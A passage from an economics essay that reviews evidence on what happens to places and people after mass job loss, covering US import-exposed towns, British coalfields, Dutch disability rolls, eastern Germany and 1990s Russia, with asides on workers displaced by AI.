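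The political effects stayed within the two main parties. With Kaveh Majlesi, the same economists found that counties exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. Exposed counties with white majorities became more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress, while exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The economists also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Those states were so close that many small changes could have tipped them, so we can learn little from the calculation about how large the effect on voters was.

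### Who recovered

China's share of the American market stopped growing around 2010. In their 2021 paper, the economists looked for a recovery over nearly a decade after that and found none in the employment rates of exposed zones. Only people aged 25 to 39 and foreign-born workers left in significant numbers. In a published comment on the paper, Bertrand (2021) noted that the expected migration to places with better jobs mostly had not happened.

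In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked individual workers' employment records, which let them follow people as well as places. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
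| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | just over −1 |

The exposed zones eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but a smaller share of their residents worked because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. For example, if a zone with 100 adults and 70 jobs grows to 104 adults and 72 jobs, its employment rate falls from 70% to about 69%.

Most of the new jobs went to people who had not held the old ones. Women took almost three-quarters of the net gain, and graduates, immigrants and young Hispanic Americans also gained jobs. The jobs were mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and they paid less than factory work. By 2019, people who had worked in a factory in 2000 had almost caught up in employment, but more of them were in low-paying industries. The lowest earners did worst. Factory workers in exposed zones were less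 likely than others to take a job in another zone.

The 2021 paper found fewer foreign-born residents in exposed zones by 2019, while the 2025 paper found that many foreign-born workers took their first American jobs there. The papers use different data and controls, and their conflicting results make the exact size of the jobs recovery less certain. Both found that the employment rate had not recovered and that few older American-born workers moved away.

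Comparisons between places also cannot show how many jobs the whole country lost. If a furniture job disappears in Hickory while a new job appears in Houston, the comparison shows only that Hickory did worse. *You Autor Know*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that populists have widely misunderstood the research. *The China shock*, a 2016 review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reported that offsetting job gains elsewhere had yet to appear. But the national ratio of jobs to working-age people rose by 0.2 points between 2001 and 2019.

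### Deaths of despair

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate of white, non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 had stopped falling in the late 1990s and begun to rise, while it kept falling in other rich countries. Between 1999 and 2013 this group's rate rose by 34 deaths per 100,000 people, and by 134 among those with no education beyond high school. The main causes of the increase were drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease. Case and Deaton later called deaths from these causes "deaths of despair", and counted about 65,000 among all Americans in 1995 and 158,000 in 2017. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach showed that part of the rise in the middle-aged death rate came from baby boomers growing older within the ten-year age band. After they corrected for this, the rate rose until 2005 and then levelled off, a trend still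 far worse than Europe's.

Case and Deaton blame the rise in deaths on a long decline in the lives of Americans without degrees, who over several generations lost good jobs, unions, stable marriages and church communities. They do not claim that deaths follow income from year to year. Black and white Americans' incomes moved similarly in this period, but Black Americans' death rate was falling.

Justin Pierce and Peter Schott tested the effect of trade with China more directly. In 2000 Congress made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Until then, they had needed renewal every year, and some would have jumped if Congress had refused. Counties whose industries had been most protected by this threat lost more factory jobs afterwards, and their residents, especially white men, became more likely to die of overdoses and suicide. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues found a larger effect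 when they studied car plant closures. Five years after a closure, nearby counties had 8.6 more opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people than similar counties whose plants had stayed open, a rise of about 85%.

The economist Christopher Ruhm replied that the drugs mattered much more than economic decline. He compared counties between 1999 and 2015 and found that overdose deaths grew somewhat faster where the economy declined. But economic change explained less than a tenth of the national rise, and perhaps none of it once he allowed for other differences between counties. As the drugs changed from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, the groups most at risk also changed.

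Abby Alpert and colleagues found strong evidence that drug supply mattered. When the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, and its maker marketed it much less there. Overdose deaths grew much more slowly in those states over the next two decades, even though two of them, Illinois and New York, had lost a great deal of industry.

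These findings are compatible because a plant closure may greatly increase the risk in one county without explaining much of a national epidemic. Most counties did not lose a plant, and overdose deaths rose in prosperous ones too. Job loss may make people more likely to take dangerous drugs, while the drug supply determines how many of them die. Ruhm's argument covers only drugs, however, and the suicide rate also rose by more than a third between 2000 and 2018.

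Recent figures also suggest that drug supply and treatment explain overdose deaths better than despair does. According to Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, the death rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 in 1999 to 32 in 2022. Deaths over twelve months peaked at 112,418 in August 2023 and fell 40%, to an estimated 66,937, in the year to April 2026. *American overdose deaths decline for third straight year to 2019 levels* (Stobbe, 2026) gives a total of about 70,000 for 2025. Factory towns did not regain their old jobs in those three years, so economic recovery is an unlikely cause of the decline. Federal health officials favour three explanations, listed in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026): wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, more addiction treatment, and changes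 in the drugs on sale. They have not worked out how much each contributed. Deaths still rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026, and Baltimore, which has lost most of its heavy industry, had 82 deaths per 100,000 residents.

### Why the damage stayed local

Places that lost their jobs were part of a country where work was still plentiful. The federal government pays for pensions, disability benefits, food aid and much of the cost of health care from taxes it collects nationwide, so these payments continue when a town's own tax revenue collapses. Autor and colleagues suggest that this money also created jobs. As factory workers in the exposed zones grew old, Social Security and Medicare paid for the care they needed, and nurses and other staff spent their wages locally.

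Detroit came closest to a local version of state failure. Its population fell from 1.85 million in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013, when the city government filed for bankruptcy with debts of about $18 billion. Police took an average of 58 minutes to answer the most urgent calls, and about 40% of the streetlights did not work. But residents continued to receive their federal benefits, while retired city employees lost part of the pensions the city owed them. The state of Michigan and private foundations helped fund a rescue.

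Migration limited the damage too, though less than economists had expected. People who left Detroit or Bronzeville could find work elsewhere, and their departure left fewer jobless people in any one place. Many of those who left were also the people best able to organise the rest. The remaining residents were a small minority of the national vote.

### If no place had jobs

The same protection would be much weaker if the whole country lost its jobs. In a country of 100 equal-sized areas, each might need 20 units of outside support a year if its jobs disappeared. If five areas lost their jobs, the other 95 could cover the cost by paying about one unit each. If 50 did, the other 50 would have to pay 20 units each, and if all 100 did, no area would have wages left to tax. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, and most of that came from people's pay.

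The money would not have to run out, however. In the 1930s employment and output fell together, so the government had less to tax. If machines replaced the workers and output did not fall, the income would go to the owners of the machines, and a government could tax them instead. Whether it would is a political question that did not come up in Hickory, because taxpayers elsewhere were already paying for its pensions.

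If jobs disappeared nationwide, people would also have nowhere better to go. Graduates and younger families would have less reason to leave, which could spare communities some of the harm Wilson described. They would bring their skills and contacts to any protest, so a jobless population that included them might be harder to ignore than the people left in Bronzeville.

Withdrawal was widespread in the American neighbourhoods and towns that lost their work. Inner cities also had serious disorder, with crime and occasional riots, but neither the regime nor the state failed. In Bronzeville in 1990, 63% of men had no job in a typical week. Among all adults, the share was 60% to 75%, depending on the area. In the hardest-hit factory towns, employment rates fell several percentage points more than elsewhere. Residents lived on federal pensions, disability and health benefits, welfare and food aid,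 help from relatives, and low-paid or illegal work.

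## British coalfields and the Netherlands since the 1970s: the jobless on disability benefits

In the American factory towns, disability payments reached far more people than the aid meant for workers displaced by trade. Britain and the Netherlands relied on such payments much more heavily. Hundreds of thousands of people who had lost industrial jobs, or could not find work after those jobs had gone, moved onto benefits meant for people too ill to work. They then counted as inactive and were left out of the unemployment rate.

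### The end of British coal

The British coal industry employed 237,000 people in 1980. In March 1984 the state-owned National Coal Board announced that it would close about twenty pits, and most of the country's miners went on strike, 142,000 of them at the peak (Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, 2025). During the strike, police charged a mass picket at Orgreave, a coking plant near Sheffield. The miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement. Of the 170 collieries open in 1984, six were still producing coal in early 2007, and the last large deep mine closed in December 2015.

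The worst violence therefore came before most of the job losses. The men at Orgreave had jobs to defend, a union to organise them and the power to strike, and miners lost all three when their pits closed. The Coal Board also offered men who left £1,000 for each year of service, and many older miners took it. The largest later protest came in October 1992, when the government announced plans to close 31 of the remaining 50 pits. Huge crowds marched in London and the government postponed some of the closures, but most of the 31 shut within a few years.

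### Where the displaced men went

Beatty, Fothergill and Powell (2007), in *Twenty years on*, used "labour-market accounts" to track what happened to the men. If a coalfield loses jobs, the men who would have held them must be working in another industry, commuting to jobs outside the area, living elsewhere, looking for work or doing none of these. The accounts below cover men aged 16 to 64 in the English and Welsh coalfields between 1981 and 2004.

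| | Men |
|---|---|
| Coal jobs lost | 222,000 |
| Natural growth in the number of working-age men | 86,600 |
| **Men needing work or another outcome** | **308,600** |
| Extra jobs in other industries in the coalfields | 132,400 |
| Net migration out of the coalfields | 57,900 |
| Net increase in commuting out | 30,700 |
| Extra men neither working nor looking for work | 162,500 |
| **Total of these outcomes** | **383,500** |

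Recorded unemployment among men fell by 74,900 even though coal mining had almost disappeared. New jobs replaced 60% of those lost in mining, and more men became inactive than found the new jobs.

Male unemployment in the South Yorkshire coalfield fell by 16,200 between 1991 and 2001, a decade in which many of its pits closed. Two-thirds of the fall came from the 10,700 men who dropped out of the labour force. A net 7,700 men moved away, while natural change added 2,900 men of working age. New work did little more than replace the jobs lost in the closures, so the number of jobs held by men there rose by only 900. Commuting hardly changed.

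Most of the men who dropped out went onto incapacity benefits, payments to people the state accepts as too ill to work. These usually paid more than unemployment benefit and did not require claimants to look for work. In August 2004, 193,000 jobless men in the English and Welsh coalfields claimed incapacity benefits, while 50,000 claimed unemployment benefit.

### Estimating hidden unemployment

Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill, of Sheffield Hallam University, estimate how many such claimants would have had jobs if work had been plentiful. They start with the share of adults claiming incapacity benefits in the parts of southern England with full employment. For each other district, they raise that share to allow for worse underlying health, and they count any claimants above the adjusted level as hidden unemployed. Suppose 12% of adults in a district claim, compared with 5% in the south,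 and the district's worse health explains three points of the difference. They would then expect 8% to claim and count the remaining 4% of adults as hidden unemployed.

The method classed about 90,000 of the 193,000 male claimants in the coalfields in 2004 as hidden unemployed. Adding them to the 50,000 men on unemployment benefit nearly triples the count of unemployed men. Beatty and Fothergill do not accuse these claimants of fraud, since doctors had certified all of them. A man with a bad back may keep a job when employers are short of staff but have no chance of getting one when many fitter men apply.

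The estimate depends on the health adjustment. If losing work made people ill, adjusting for their poor health hides some of the damage done by the closures. If mining left injuries that the health data do not capture, the estimate includes some men who could not have worked anywhere. The estimate covers people who could have worked under full employment, though most of them had given up looking for jobs.

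Sheffield Hallam University estimated that, nationally in 2022, almost 800,000 of the more than 2.5 million people out of work on incapacity benefits would have had jobs in a fully employed economy. These hidden unemployed were concentrated in older industrial areas and some seaside towns. Beatty and Fothergill updated the health adjustment and reached a similar view in *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants* (2023).

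### The coalfields forty years after the strike

By 2023 nearly all the former miners had reached pension age, but benefit claims in the coalfields continued. Fothergill, Gore and Leather (2024), in *The State of the Coalfields 2024*, counted just over 400,000 people on incapacity benefits in the coalfields of England, Scotland and Wales. They attribute this to competition for jobs, in which fitter people took the available work and people with health problems went onto benefits, whether or not they had been miners. Women, few of whom had worked in mining, eventually claimed these benefits too.

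| | Former coalfields | Great Britain | South East England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, 2023 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Employment rate, ages 16–64 without students, 2023 | 77.4% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Adults aged 16–64 on incapacity benefits, 2023 | 11.3% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Adults aged 16–64 on any out-of-work benefit, 2023 | 16.6% | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| Adults aged 16–64 with a degree-level qualification, 2023 | 34% | 44% | 46% |
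| Jobs located there per 100 working-age residents, 2022 | 57 | 75 | 74 |

Health in the coalfields is worse than average, although the unemployment rate alone would suggest a full recovery. Life expectancy is about a year below the British figure. In the English and Welsh coalfields, 7.1% of residents reported bad or very bad health in the 2021 census, compared with 5.2% across the two countries. Mining accounts for less of this ill health each year, because few residents have ever been miners.

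Jobs did return to the coalfields, where the total rose by 220,000 between 2012 and 2022. Warehouses, often built on old colliery sites, now employ about 176,000 people. Much of the work is badly paid and physically hard, and employers have filled many of the jobs with young migrants. Between 2011 and 2021 the number of working-age residents born abroad rose by more than 100,000 in the English and Welsh coalfields. As in the American towns exposed to Chinese imports, new jobs do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones.

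The generation that grew up after the pit closures was not unemployable, but many of those best placed to find good work found it somewhere else. Children in the coalfields do only slightly worse at school than the national average, and about as many 16- and 17-year-olds as elsewhere are outside education, training and work. Fothergill and colleagues blame the shortage of graduates on young people leaving for university and not coming back, because half the employed residents of the coalfields are in manual jobs.

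Some pit villages are much worse off than the averages show. In Maerdy, at the head of a valley in South Wales, 53% of working-age adults had a job in 2021 and 38% were on out-of-work benefits in 2023. Aylesham, a pit village in Kent, had an employment rate of 76%, above the average for England and Wales. Kent's coalfield was small, and people in Aylesham could find work in neighbouring towns that had not lost their jobs.

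### Why Dutch employers and unions preferred disability

The Dutch disability scheme began in 1967 and insured every employee against loss of earnings from any illness or injury, whether or not work had caused it. By the mid-1980s about 12% of insured workers were drawing benefits, up from 4% in the late 1960s. Aarts, Burkhauser and de Jong, in *The Dutch Disease*, described disability as an epidemic that gripped Western industrial countries in the 1970s, and the Netherlands had the worst case.

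Koning and Lindeboom (2015), in *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands*, explain the movement of jobless workers onto disability benefits by the financial incentives of workers and employers. Unemployment and disability insurance both replaced 70% of lost earnings, but only unemployment insurance had a time limit and required people to look for work. Collective agreements also often topped up disability benefit to 80% or 90% in the first years. Dismissing a worker generally cost the employer a month's salary for each year of service, which could reach three or four years' pay for an older worker. If the worker went onto disability benefit instead, the firm paid nothing, because until 1996 shared insurance funds covered both sick pay and the benefit.

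If a Dutch steel firm wanted to shed a third of its staff, a 56-year-old worker with a bad knee might claim disability benefits. The firm would save a large severance payment, he would have a secure income until his pension, and his union would avoid a fight over compulsory redundancies. Employers' organisations and unions also ran the bodies that administered the claims, so neither had a reason to refuse him. Until 1987, assessors could also treat a partly disabled person as fully disabled if suitable jobs were scarce.

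Leo Aarts and Philip de Jong used medical information to estimate that between 33% and 51% of people receiving disability benefit in the 1980s were really unemployed. Pierre Koning and Daniel van Vuuren inferred that about a quarter of new claims from 1993 to 2002 were hidden unemployment, because wages and the growth of an industry affected how many of its workers went onto disability benefit, though they should not affect how many fall ill. The first estimate covers everyone on benefit and the second only new claimants, so the lower figure does not prove that hidden unemployment among claimants had declined.

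### Approaching a million

By 1990 the Netherlands had close to 900,000 people on disability benefits, and spending on disability programmes had reached 4.2% of national income. That year the prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, said the country was sick and promised to resign if the number of claimants reached a million. Contributions from wages funded the benefits, so each new claimant made it slightly more expensive to employ everyone else.

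In 1991 the Dutch government proposed cutting disability benefits. About a quarter of a million people marched in The Hague, largely union members with jobs who stood to lose their insurance. The dispute nearly split the Labour Party, which was in the coalition. The cuts of 1993 achieved little, because unions negotiated private supplements that made up most of the difference. At the 1994 election the two governing parties together lost 32 of their 103 seats.

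Later reforms worked better, mainly by changing what employers had to pay and do.

| Year | Reform | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | The state re-examines existing claimants | Five points less chance of still drawing the benefit; stopped after two years |
| 1996 | Firms pay their own sick workers | Absence falls |
| 1998 | A firm pays higher premiums if more of its workers claim | 15% fewer new claims at firms whose premiums rose unexpectedly |
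| 2002 | Gatekeeper protocol | With related measures, about 40% fewer awards |
| 2006 | Workers must lose 35% of earning capacity to qualify, up from 15% | Refusals rise sharply |

Under the Gatekeeper protocol, the employer and the sick worker must assess the problem within six weeks and agree on a plan for returning to work within eight. The state will not consider a disability claim without a report on what they tried, and it can order a negligent employer to keep paying wages. In 2004 the government extended the wait before a worker can claim from one year to two. New awards fell from 1.4% of insured workers in 2001 to 0.8% in 2004 and about 0.5% in 2012.

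The rolls shrank more slowly because only about 11% of claimants left each year. At that rate, new awards to 1.4% of insured workers each year would eventually keep nearly 13% of them on benefit, while new awards to 0.5% would keep about 4.5%. The actual share on benefit fell from 11% in 2001 to 7.2% in 2012. The number of claimants peaked at just under a million in 2002, long after Lubbers left office.

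### Where the claimants went

The best evidence on people who lost benefit comes from the Dutch re-examinations of 1993, which were stricter for younger claimants. *Social Support Substitution and the Earnings Rebound* (Borghans, Gielen and Luttmer, 2014) compared people on either side of the age cut-off. For each euro of disability benefit that a person lost, earnings rose by 62 cents on average and other state benefits by 30 cents. Eight years later, the increase in other benefits was still 20 cents per euro lost.

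Many long-term claimants could therefore work when they had to. But 62 cents is an average that includes people who found no job. It also comes from people whom stricter examiners removed from the rolls, presumably the healthiest, during a decade when Dutch employment was growing quickly. The same reform in a country without vacancies might have moved most of them to social assistance.

It is less clear that new applicants did well. A field experiment with stricter screening found no increase in unemployment claims, which suggests that most of the people deterred from claiming disability benefit went back to work. Among men, the employment gap between those in good and bad health narrowed by about five percentage points after 2002, while among women it did not change. But Koning and Lindeboom report that more people in poor health were left with neither a job nor disability benefit. Employers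 seem to have become warier of hiring them on permanent contracts, since a firm could owe two years of wages and ten years of benefit for one worker. People without a permanent contract, whose benefits employers do not have to pay for, made up 42% of new awards in 2007 and 55% in 2011.

### Disability and low-skilled job loss in the United States

American disability rolls also grew, from a lower base. In *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), David Autor and Mark Duggan reported that the share of working-age adults on federal disability insurance rose by 60% between 1984 and 2001. Congress made it easier to qualify in 1984. The formula also ties benefits to average wages, so as the pay of unskilled workers fell behind the average, their benefits came closer to what they could earn.

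Autor and Duggan compared US states whose disability benefits rose by different amounts relative to local low wages, and states whose industries suffered different losses. After 1984, high-school dropouts who lost their jobs were about twice as likely as before to leave the labour force. They calculated that this change lowered the national unemployment rate by half a percentage point. Autor and Duggan (2006) found that the ageing of the baby boom generation had contributed little to the growth in the number of people on disability benefits and that better health had probably reduced disabling illness, although more women had become eligible because more of them worked.

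The American disability rolls peaked at nearly nine million workers in 2014 and fell below 7.5 million by 2024, as the labour market tightened and officials approved fewer claims. Like the Dutch decline, this suggests that reliance on benefits need not be permanent when jobs are available.

### Did the money buy quiet?

After 1985 the coalfields had high economic inactivity and poor health but little collective unrest. Benefits may have kept people quiet, but people in Marienthal were quiet on much less money, and the closures had also left the miners with little means of organising. A case in which a government withdrew some of the support helps separate these explanations.

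From 2010 the British government cut benefits and local services to reduce its deficit. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Thiemo Fetzer used Beatty and Fothergill's estimates of how much each district would lose from the benefit cuts, which ranged from about £180 a year per working-age adult in the City of London to more than £900 in Blackpool. He compared changes in the vote for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, in districts that lost more and districts that lost less. Before the cuts, the UKIP vote had moved similarly in both groups.

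An average-sized cut was associated with a UKIP vote about three and a half percentage points higher in the 2014 European election, and between 11 and 12 points higher in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum. Fetzer also used a household survey to follow individuals, and found that people whose housing benefit was cut in 2013 because they had a spare room became more likely to support UKIP and to feel that officials did not care about them. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of districts because the survey tracked the people who lost money.

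He estimated that without austerity the Leave vote could have been up to 9.5 percentage points lower. Leave won with 51.9%, so an effect a quarter that size would have changed the result. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that UKIP votes translate into Leave votes at the rate found across districts. The cuts also fell most heavily on places with many claimants, low education and a long industrial decline, which may have reacted more strongly to immigration or the financial crisis. The Liberal Democrats stopped attracting protest votes when they joined the government in 2010, and UKIP may have picked up some of those votes.

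Fetzer's result resembles the finding that German towns with deeper cuts gave the Nazis more votes, though UKIP was a legal party seeking a referendum, and Parliament carried out the outcome. In Mansfield and Bolsover, both former mining districts, about 70% of voters chose to leave the EU. Benefits had not made people there content, but losing some of that money seems to have led some of them to vote for UKIP or Leave.

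Generous support did not keep Dutch politics calm. In May 2002, when the disability rolls were near their peak and the main reforms had not yet taken effect, the party of the murdered populist Pim Fortuyn won 17% of the vote, largely on immigration and public services. In the British coalfields, a crowd attacked a hotel housing asylum seekers in August 2024, during riots that followed false rumours about a knife attack in Southport. The hotel was at Manvers, near Rotherham, on the site of a former colliery, and more than fifty police officers were hurt. There were also riots in places that had never had a mine, so the Manvers attack is weak evidence about the effects of the closures.

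### Britain's unfinished reform

In September 2023, about 3.3 million people in Great Britain claimed incapacity benefits, or 8.1% of those aged 16 to 64. Claims rose quickly after the pandemic, especially for mental illness and among the young, so lost industrial jobs explain only part of the total. The Institute for Fiscal Studies put spending on health-related benefits for working-age people at £48 billion in 2023–24, a little under 2% of national income.

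In March 2025 the Labour government proposed tighter rules for Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability, and a lower incapacity payment for new claimants. Ministers argued that the system discouraged people from trying to work. Disability groups replied that the savings would come from people who could not work. After more than 120 Labour MPs threatened to vote against the bill, the government dropped the tighter rules and referred the issue to a review, but it kept the lower incapacity payment. Since April 2026 most new claimants have received about £50 a week in extra support on health grounds, compared with £97 for earlier claimants.

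Fothergill has made a different objection. He told Channel 4 News that Britain had stopped subsidising industry, but "we're paying to keep people on benefit instead". In the Netherlands around 1990, when about 12% of insured workers were on disability benefits, each 1% of insured workers on benefits cost roughly 0.35% of national income. This ratio matters for any plan to support workers displaced by AI. By 2007 Dutch spending had halved to 2.1% of national income, slightly below Sweden's.

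Withdrawal was widespread in the British coalfields, and the miners' strike brought serious disorder before most of the pits had closed. The Netherlands had mass protest but no breakdown, and neither country came near regime failure. In 2004, 243,000 men in the English and Welsh coalfields were on incapacity or unemployment benefits. In 2023, about 590,000 people across all the British coalfields, one working-age adult in six, were on out-of-work benefits. The Dutch disability rolls peaked at nearly a million people, many of whom were ill whatever the state of the job market. People in Britain lived mainly on flat-rate state benefits and, at first, redundancy money, while Dutch claimants received most of their former wage.

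## Eastern Germany and Russia in the 1990s: sudden job loss with and without support

Eastern Germany lost more than a third of its jobs in about three years, whereas British and Dutch industry shed workers over decades. Russia's output shrank by an even larger share over the 1990s. In both places the state had guaranteed everyone work, so hardly anyone had ever been openly unemployed. Eastern Germans had just joined a rich country, which paid them while they were out of work. Most Russians kept their jobs, but many went months without wages.

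### Three years in eastern Germany

East Germany adopted the West German currency on 1 July 1990, and employers converted wages at one to one. According to German History in Documents and Images, eastern industry faced global competition almost overnight. Eastern shoppers switched to western goods, and customers in the Soviet Union could not pay in western money. Unions and employers' associations then agreed to raise eastern wages quickly towards western levels. In 1991 the economist George Akerlof and his colleagues calculated that only about 8% of workers in the big industrial combines were in combines that could cover their running costs.

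Output in eastern Germany fell by about 30% and employment by 35% between 1989 and 1992, according to the economist Michael Burda. About 9.7 million people worked in East Germany in 1989 and about 6.2 million in 1993. Only one job in four survived in mining and manufacturing, according to *Privatization and Deindustrialization in East Germany*.

In 1990 the Treuhand, a government agency, took over the state-owned firms and their roughly 4.1 million employees. By the end of 1994 it had sold most of the firms and closed about a third, and only 66,000 people still worked for it or for the firms it held. Many easterners believe that it shut sound firms to protect western competitors. In *The Big Sell*, Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk used firm-level records to test whether the Treuhand had sold the most competitive firms. Firms that were more productive at the start were more likely to find a buyer,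 sold for higher prices and were more likely to exist twenty years later. This is evidence against a general policy of closing the best firms, but it cannot show how many weaker firms might have survived with subsidies.

### Pay without work

In the spring of 1991 about two million eastern Germans were on short-time work, many of them with no hours at all, while the Federal Labour Office paid most of their wages. In 1992 an average of about 1.2 million people were registered as unemployed. About 800,000 more had taken early retirement, available from age 55, about 400,000 had temporary jobs on public works, and more than 400,000 were in training. Registered unemployment was about 15%, but counting people on short-time work and public works raises the rate above 30%.

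Governments in western Germany sent DM 139 billion east in 1991, well over half the value of the east's output, and about DM 180 billion in 1992, or roughly DM 11,000 per eastern resident. Western Germans outnumbered eastern Germans four to one, so the 1992 transfers cost less than DM 3,000 per westerner, or about 6% of western output in total. As in the American factory towns, the money for pensions and benefits came from taxes paid in regions that had kept their jobs.

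Retraining had mixed results in eastern Germany. Michael Lechner, Ruth Miquel and Conny Wunsch followed participants for eight years and compared them with similar unemployed people who had not trained. Most courses eventually raised employment and earnings, but the longest ones did not help men, partly because officials had badly misjudged which skills employers would want. Officials retraining people displaced by AI would also have to predict which skills employers will want.

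### Births, departures and life satisfaction

Births in eastern Germany fell by about 60% between 1989 and 1994, from roughly 199,000 a year to 79,000. At the 1994 rates, a woman would have had fewer than 0.8 children in her lifetime. The economic slump was probably only one reason. East German women had usually had their first child in their early twenties, and after reunification they began to wait longer, as western women did. The eastern birth rate had caught up with the western one by about 2010. Using a long-running German household survey, the demographer Michaela Kreyenfeld found that insecure work did not generally delay motherhood. Well-educated women tended to wait when their work was insecure, while some less educated women had children sooner.

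Between 1991 and 2017, about 1.2 million more people moved from eastern to western Germany than the other way. Many were young, and young women left in especially large numbers. Their departure reduced the number of jobless people in the east, but it also left towns with older populations and fewer customers and taxpayers.

In the same household survey, average life satisfaction in the east fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale between 1990 and 1991 and took most of the decade to recover. Paul Frijters and colleagues attributed more than a third of the later rise to higher household incomes. Unemployed people were much less satisfied than workers with similar incomes, as Jahoda would have expected.

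### Resentment and the far-right vote

Job losses brought protests, including mass demonstrations in Leipzig in 1991 and a miners' hunger strike at Bischofferode in 1993. Crowds also attacked foreigners. In August 1992 a mob besieged a hostel in Rostock for several nights and set it on fire while neighbours applauded. Alan Krueger and Jörn-Steffen Pischke counted such attacks by county from newspaper reports and found that they were more common in the east, but that within the east and within the west, unemployment was a poor predictor of where they happened. Using monthly police figures for the federal states from 1996 to 1999, Armin Falk and colleagues later found that right-wing crime rose with unemployment.

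Kellermann (2024), in *Trust we lost*, found in survey data that people who had lost their jobs during the Treuhand's privatisations had less trust and less interest in politics than other easterners. This fits the withdrawal found in Marienthal, but the eastern Germans' withdrawal lasted for years and they had far more generous support. Related research on the same layoffs found that the effects were stronger among people who had stayed in the east, and that nostalgia and disappointment with the transition explained them better than money worries did.

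At first, the Party of Democratic Socialism, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, benefited from this anger. Between 1990 and 1994 its vote rose by about 1.5 percentage points more in municipalities where the Treuhand had privatised firms than in others, even after allowing for job losses and emigration. Some of the anger was therefore probably about how firms were privatised, and people who had kept their jobs could share it.

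The far right made its big gains much later. In Saxony-Anhalt's 2026 state election, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8% of the vote and the Christian Democrats won 17.2%, according to openDemocracy's *Germany's far-right surge is not just about the East*. Eastern unemployment had peaked at nearly 19% in 2005, eight years before the AfD was founded, and had fallen by more than half by the time of the election. Current joblessness therefore explains little of the vote. Resentment from the 1990s may explain more, and the AfD appeals to it by speaking of easterners' stolen working lives.

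The best evidence that economic shocks move votes to the German far right covers the whole country, not only the east. *Globalization and Its (Dis-)Content* (Dippel, Gold and Heblich, 2015) found that between 1987 and 2009, extreme-right parties won more votes in places that faced more import competition from China and Eastern Europe. No other group of parties clearly gained or lost. But the extreme-right parties were tiny, and the study ends before the founding of the AfD and the refugee arrivals of 2015.

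### Russia's unpaid jobs

Russia freed most prices in January 1992, and inflation soon destroyed people's savings. By the late 1990s output had fallen to about 60% of its 1991 level, according to IZA World of Labor's *The labor market in Russia, 2000–2017*, but the labour market avoided the collapse that economists had expected.

| | Eastern Germany | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | about 30% (1989–1992) | about 40% (1991 to the late 1990s) |
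| Fall in employment | 35% (1989–1992) | 15% (1991 to the late 1990s) |
| Unemployment rate | above 15% by 1992 | peak of 14% in 1999 |
| Real wages | rose | fell by two-thirds |

If employment had fallen as much as output, 40 of every 100 Russian workers would have lost their jobs rather than 15. By this crude measure, another 25 had jobs but little to do. The true number was probably smaller, since official figures may exaggerate the fall in output.

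Russian employers avoided mass dismissals by cutting what they paid workers. They often paid wages late, and when prices were rising quickly, a wage paid three months late had lost much of its value. Firms also put people on unpaid leave, cut their hours or paid them in goods. In surveys in the late 1990s, more than half of employees said their employer owed them wages.

Workers had reasons to stay. Many depended on the factory for a flat, a clinic or a nursery place, unemployment benefit was very low, and those who left might never receive the wages they were owed. Earle and Sabirianova (2002), in *How Late to Pay?*, add that late payment became easier to sustain as it spread, because workers had less reason to move if other local employers also paid late.

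Like British miners on incapacity benefit, these Russians were missing from the unemployment figures. Unlike the miners, who had an income but no job, the Russians kept their jobs and much of what Jahoda thought a job gives besides pay, but they often had no income.

### The rise in deaths

Russian men's life expectancy fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, according to Brainerd and Cutler's *Autopsy on an Empire* (2005). Women's fell by 3.3 years. The death rate rose by 74% among men aged 35 to 44 but by only 14% among men aged 75 to 84, and infant deaths became less common. Heart and circulatory diseases accounted for 42% of the increase in male deaths, and accidents, violence, suicide and alcohol poisoning for another 33%.

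The death rate of Russian men aged 20 to 64 rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* (Grigoriev, Jasilionis and colleagues, 2026). Those who died were often middle-aged people with little education, as in the American "deaths of despair", but the American increase was far smaller. Hunger does not seem to have been the cause, since Brainerd and Cutler found no rise in the share of Russians who were underweight, and poverty did not predict who died.

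In eastern Germany, men's life expectancy dipped briefly around 1990, partly because of a jump in road deaths, and then rose quickly. Mass job loss therefore does not have to cause a wave of deaths.

### The dispute over privatisation

In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) blamed the rise in deaths on the speed at which governments sold or gave away state firms. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it had transferred at least a quarter of its large state enterprises within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After allowing for income, other reforms and starting conditions, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in male deaths and a 56% rise in male unemployment. They suggested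 that the unemployment might explain the extra deaths.

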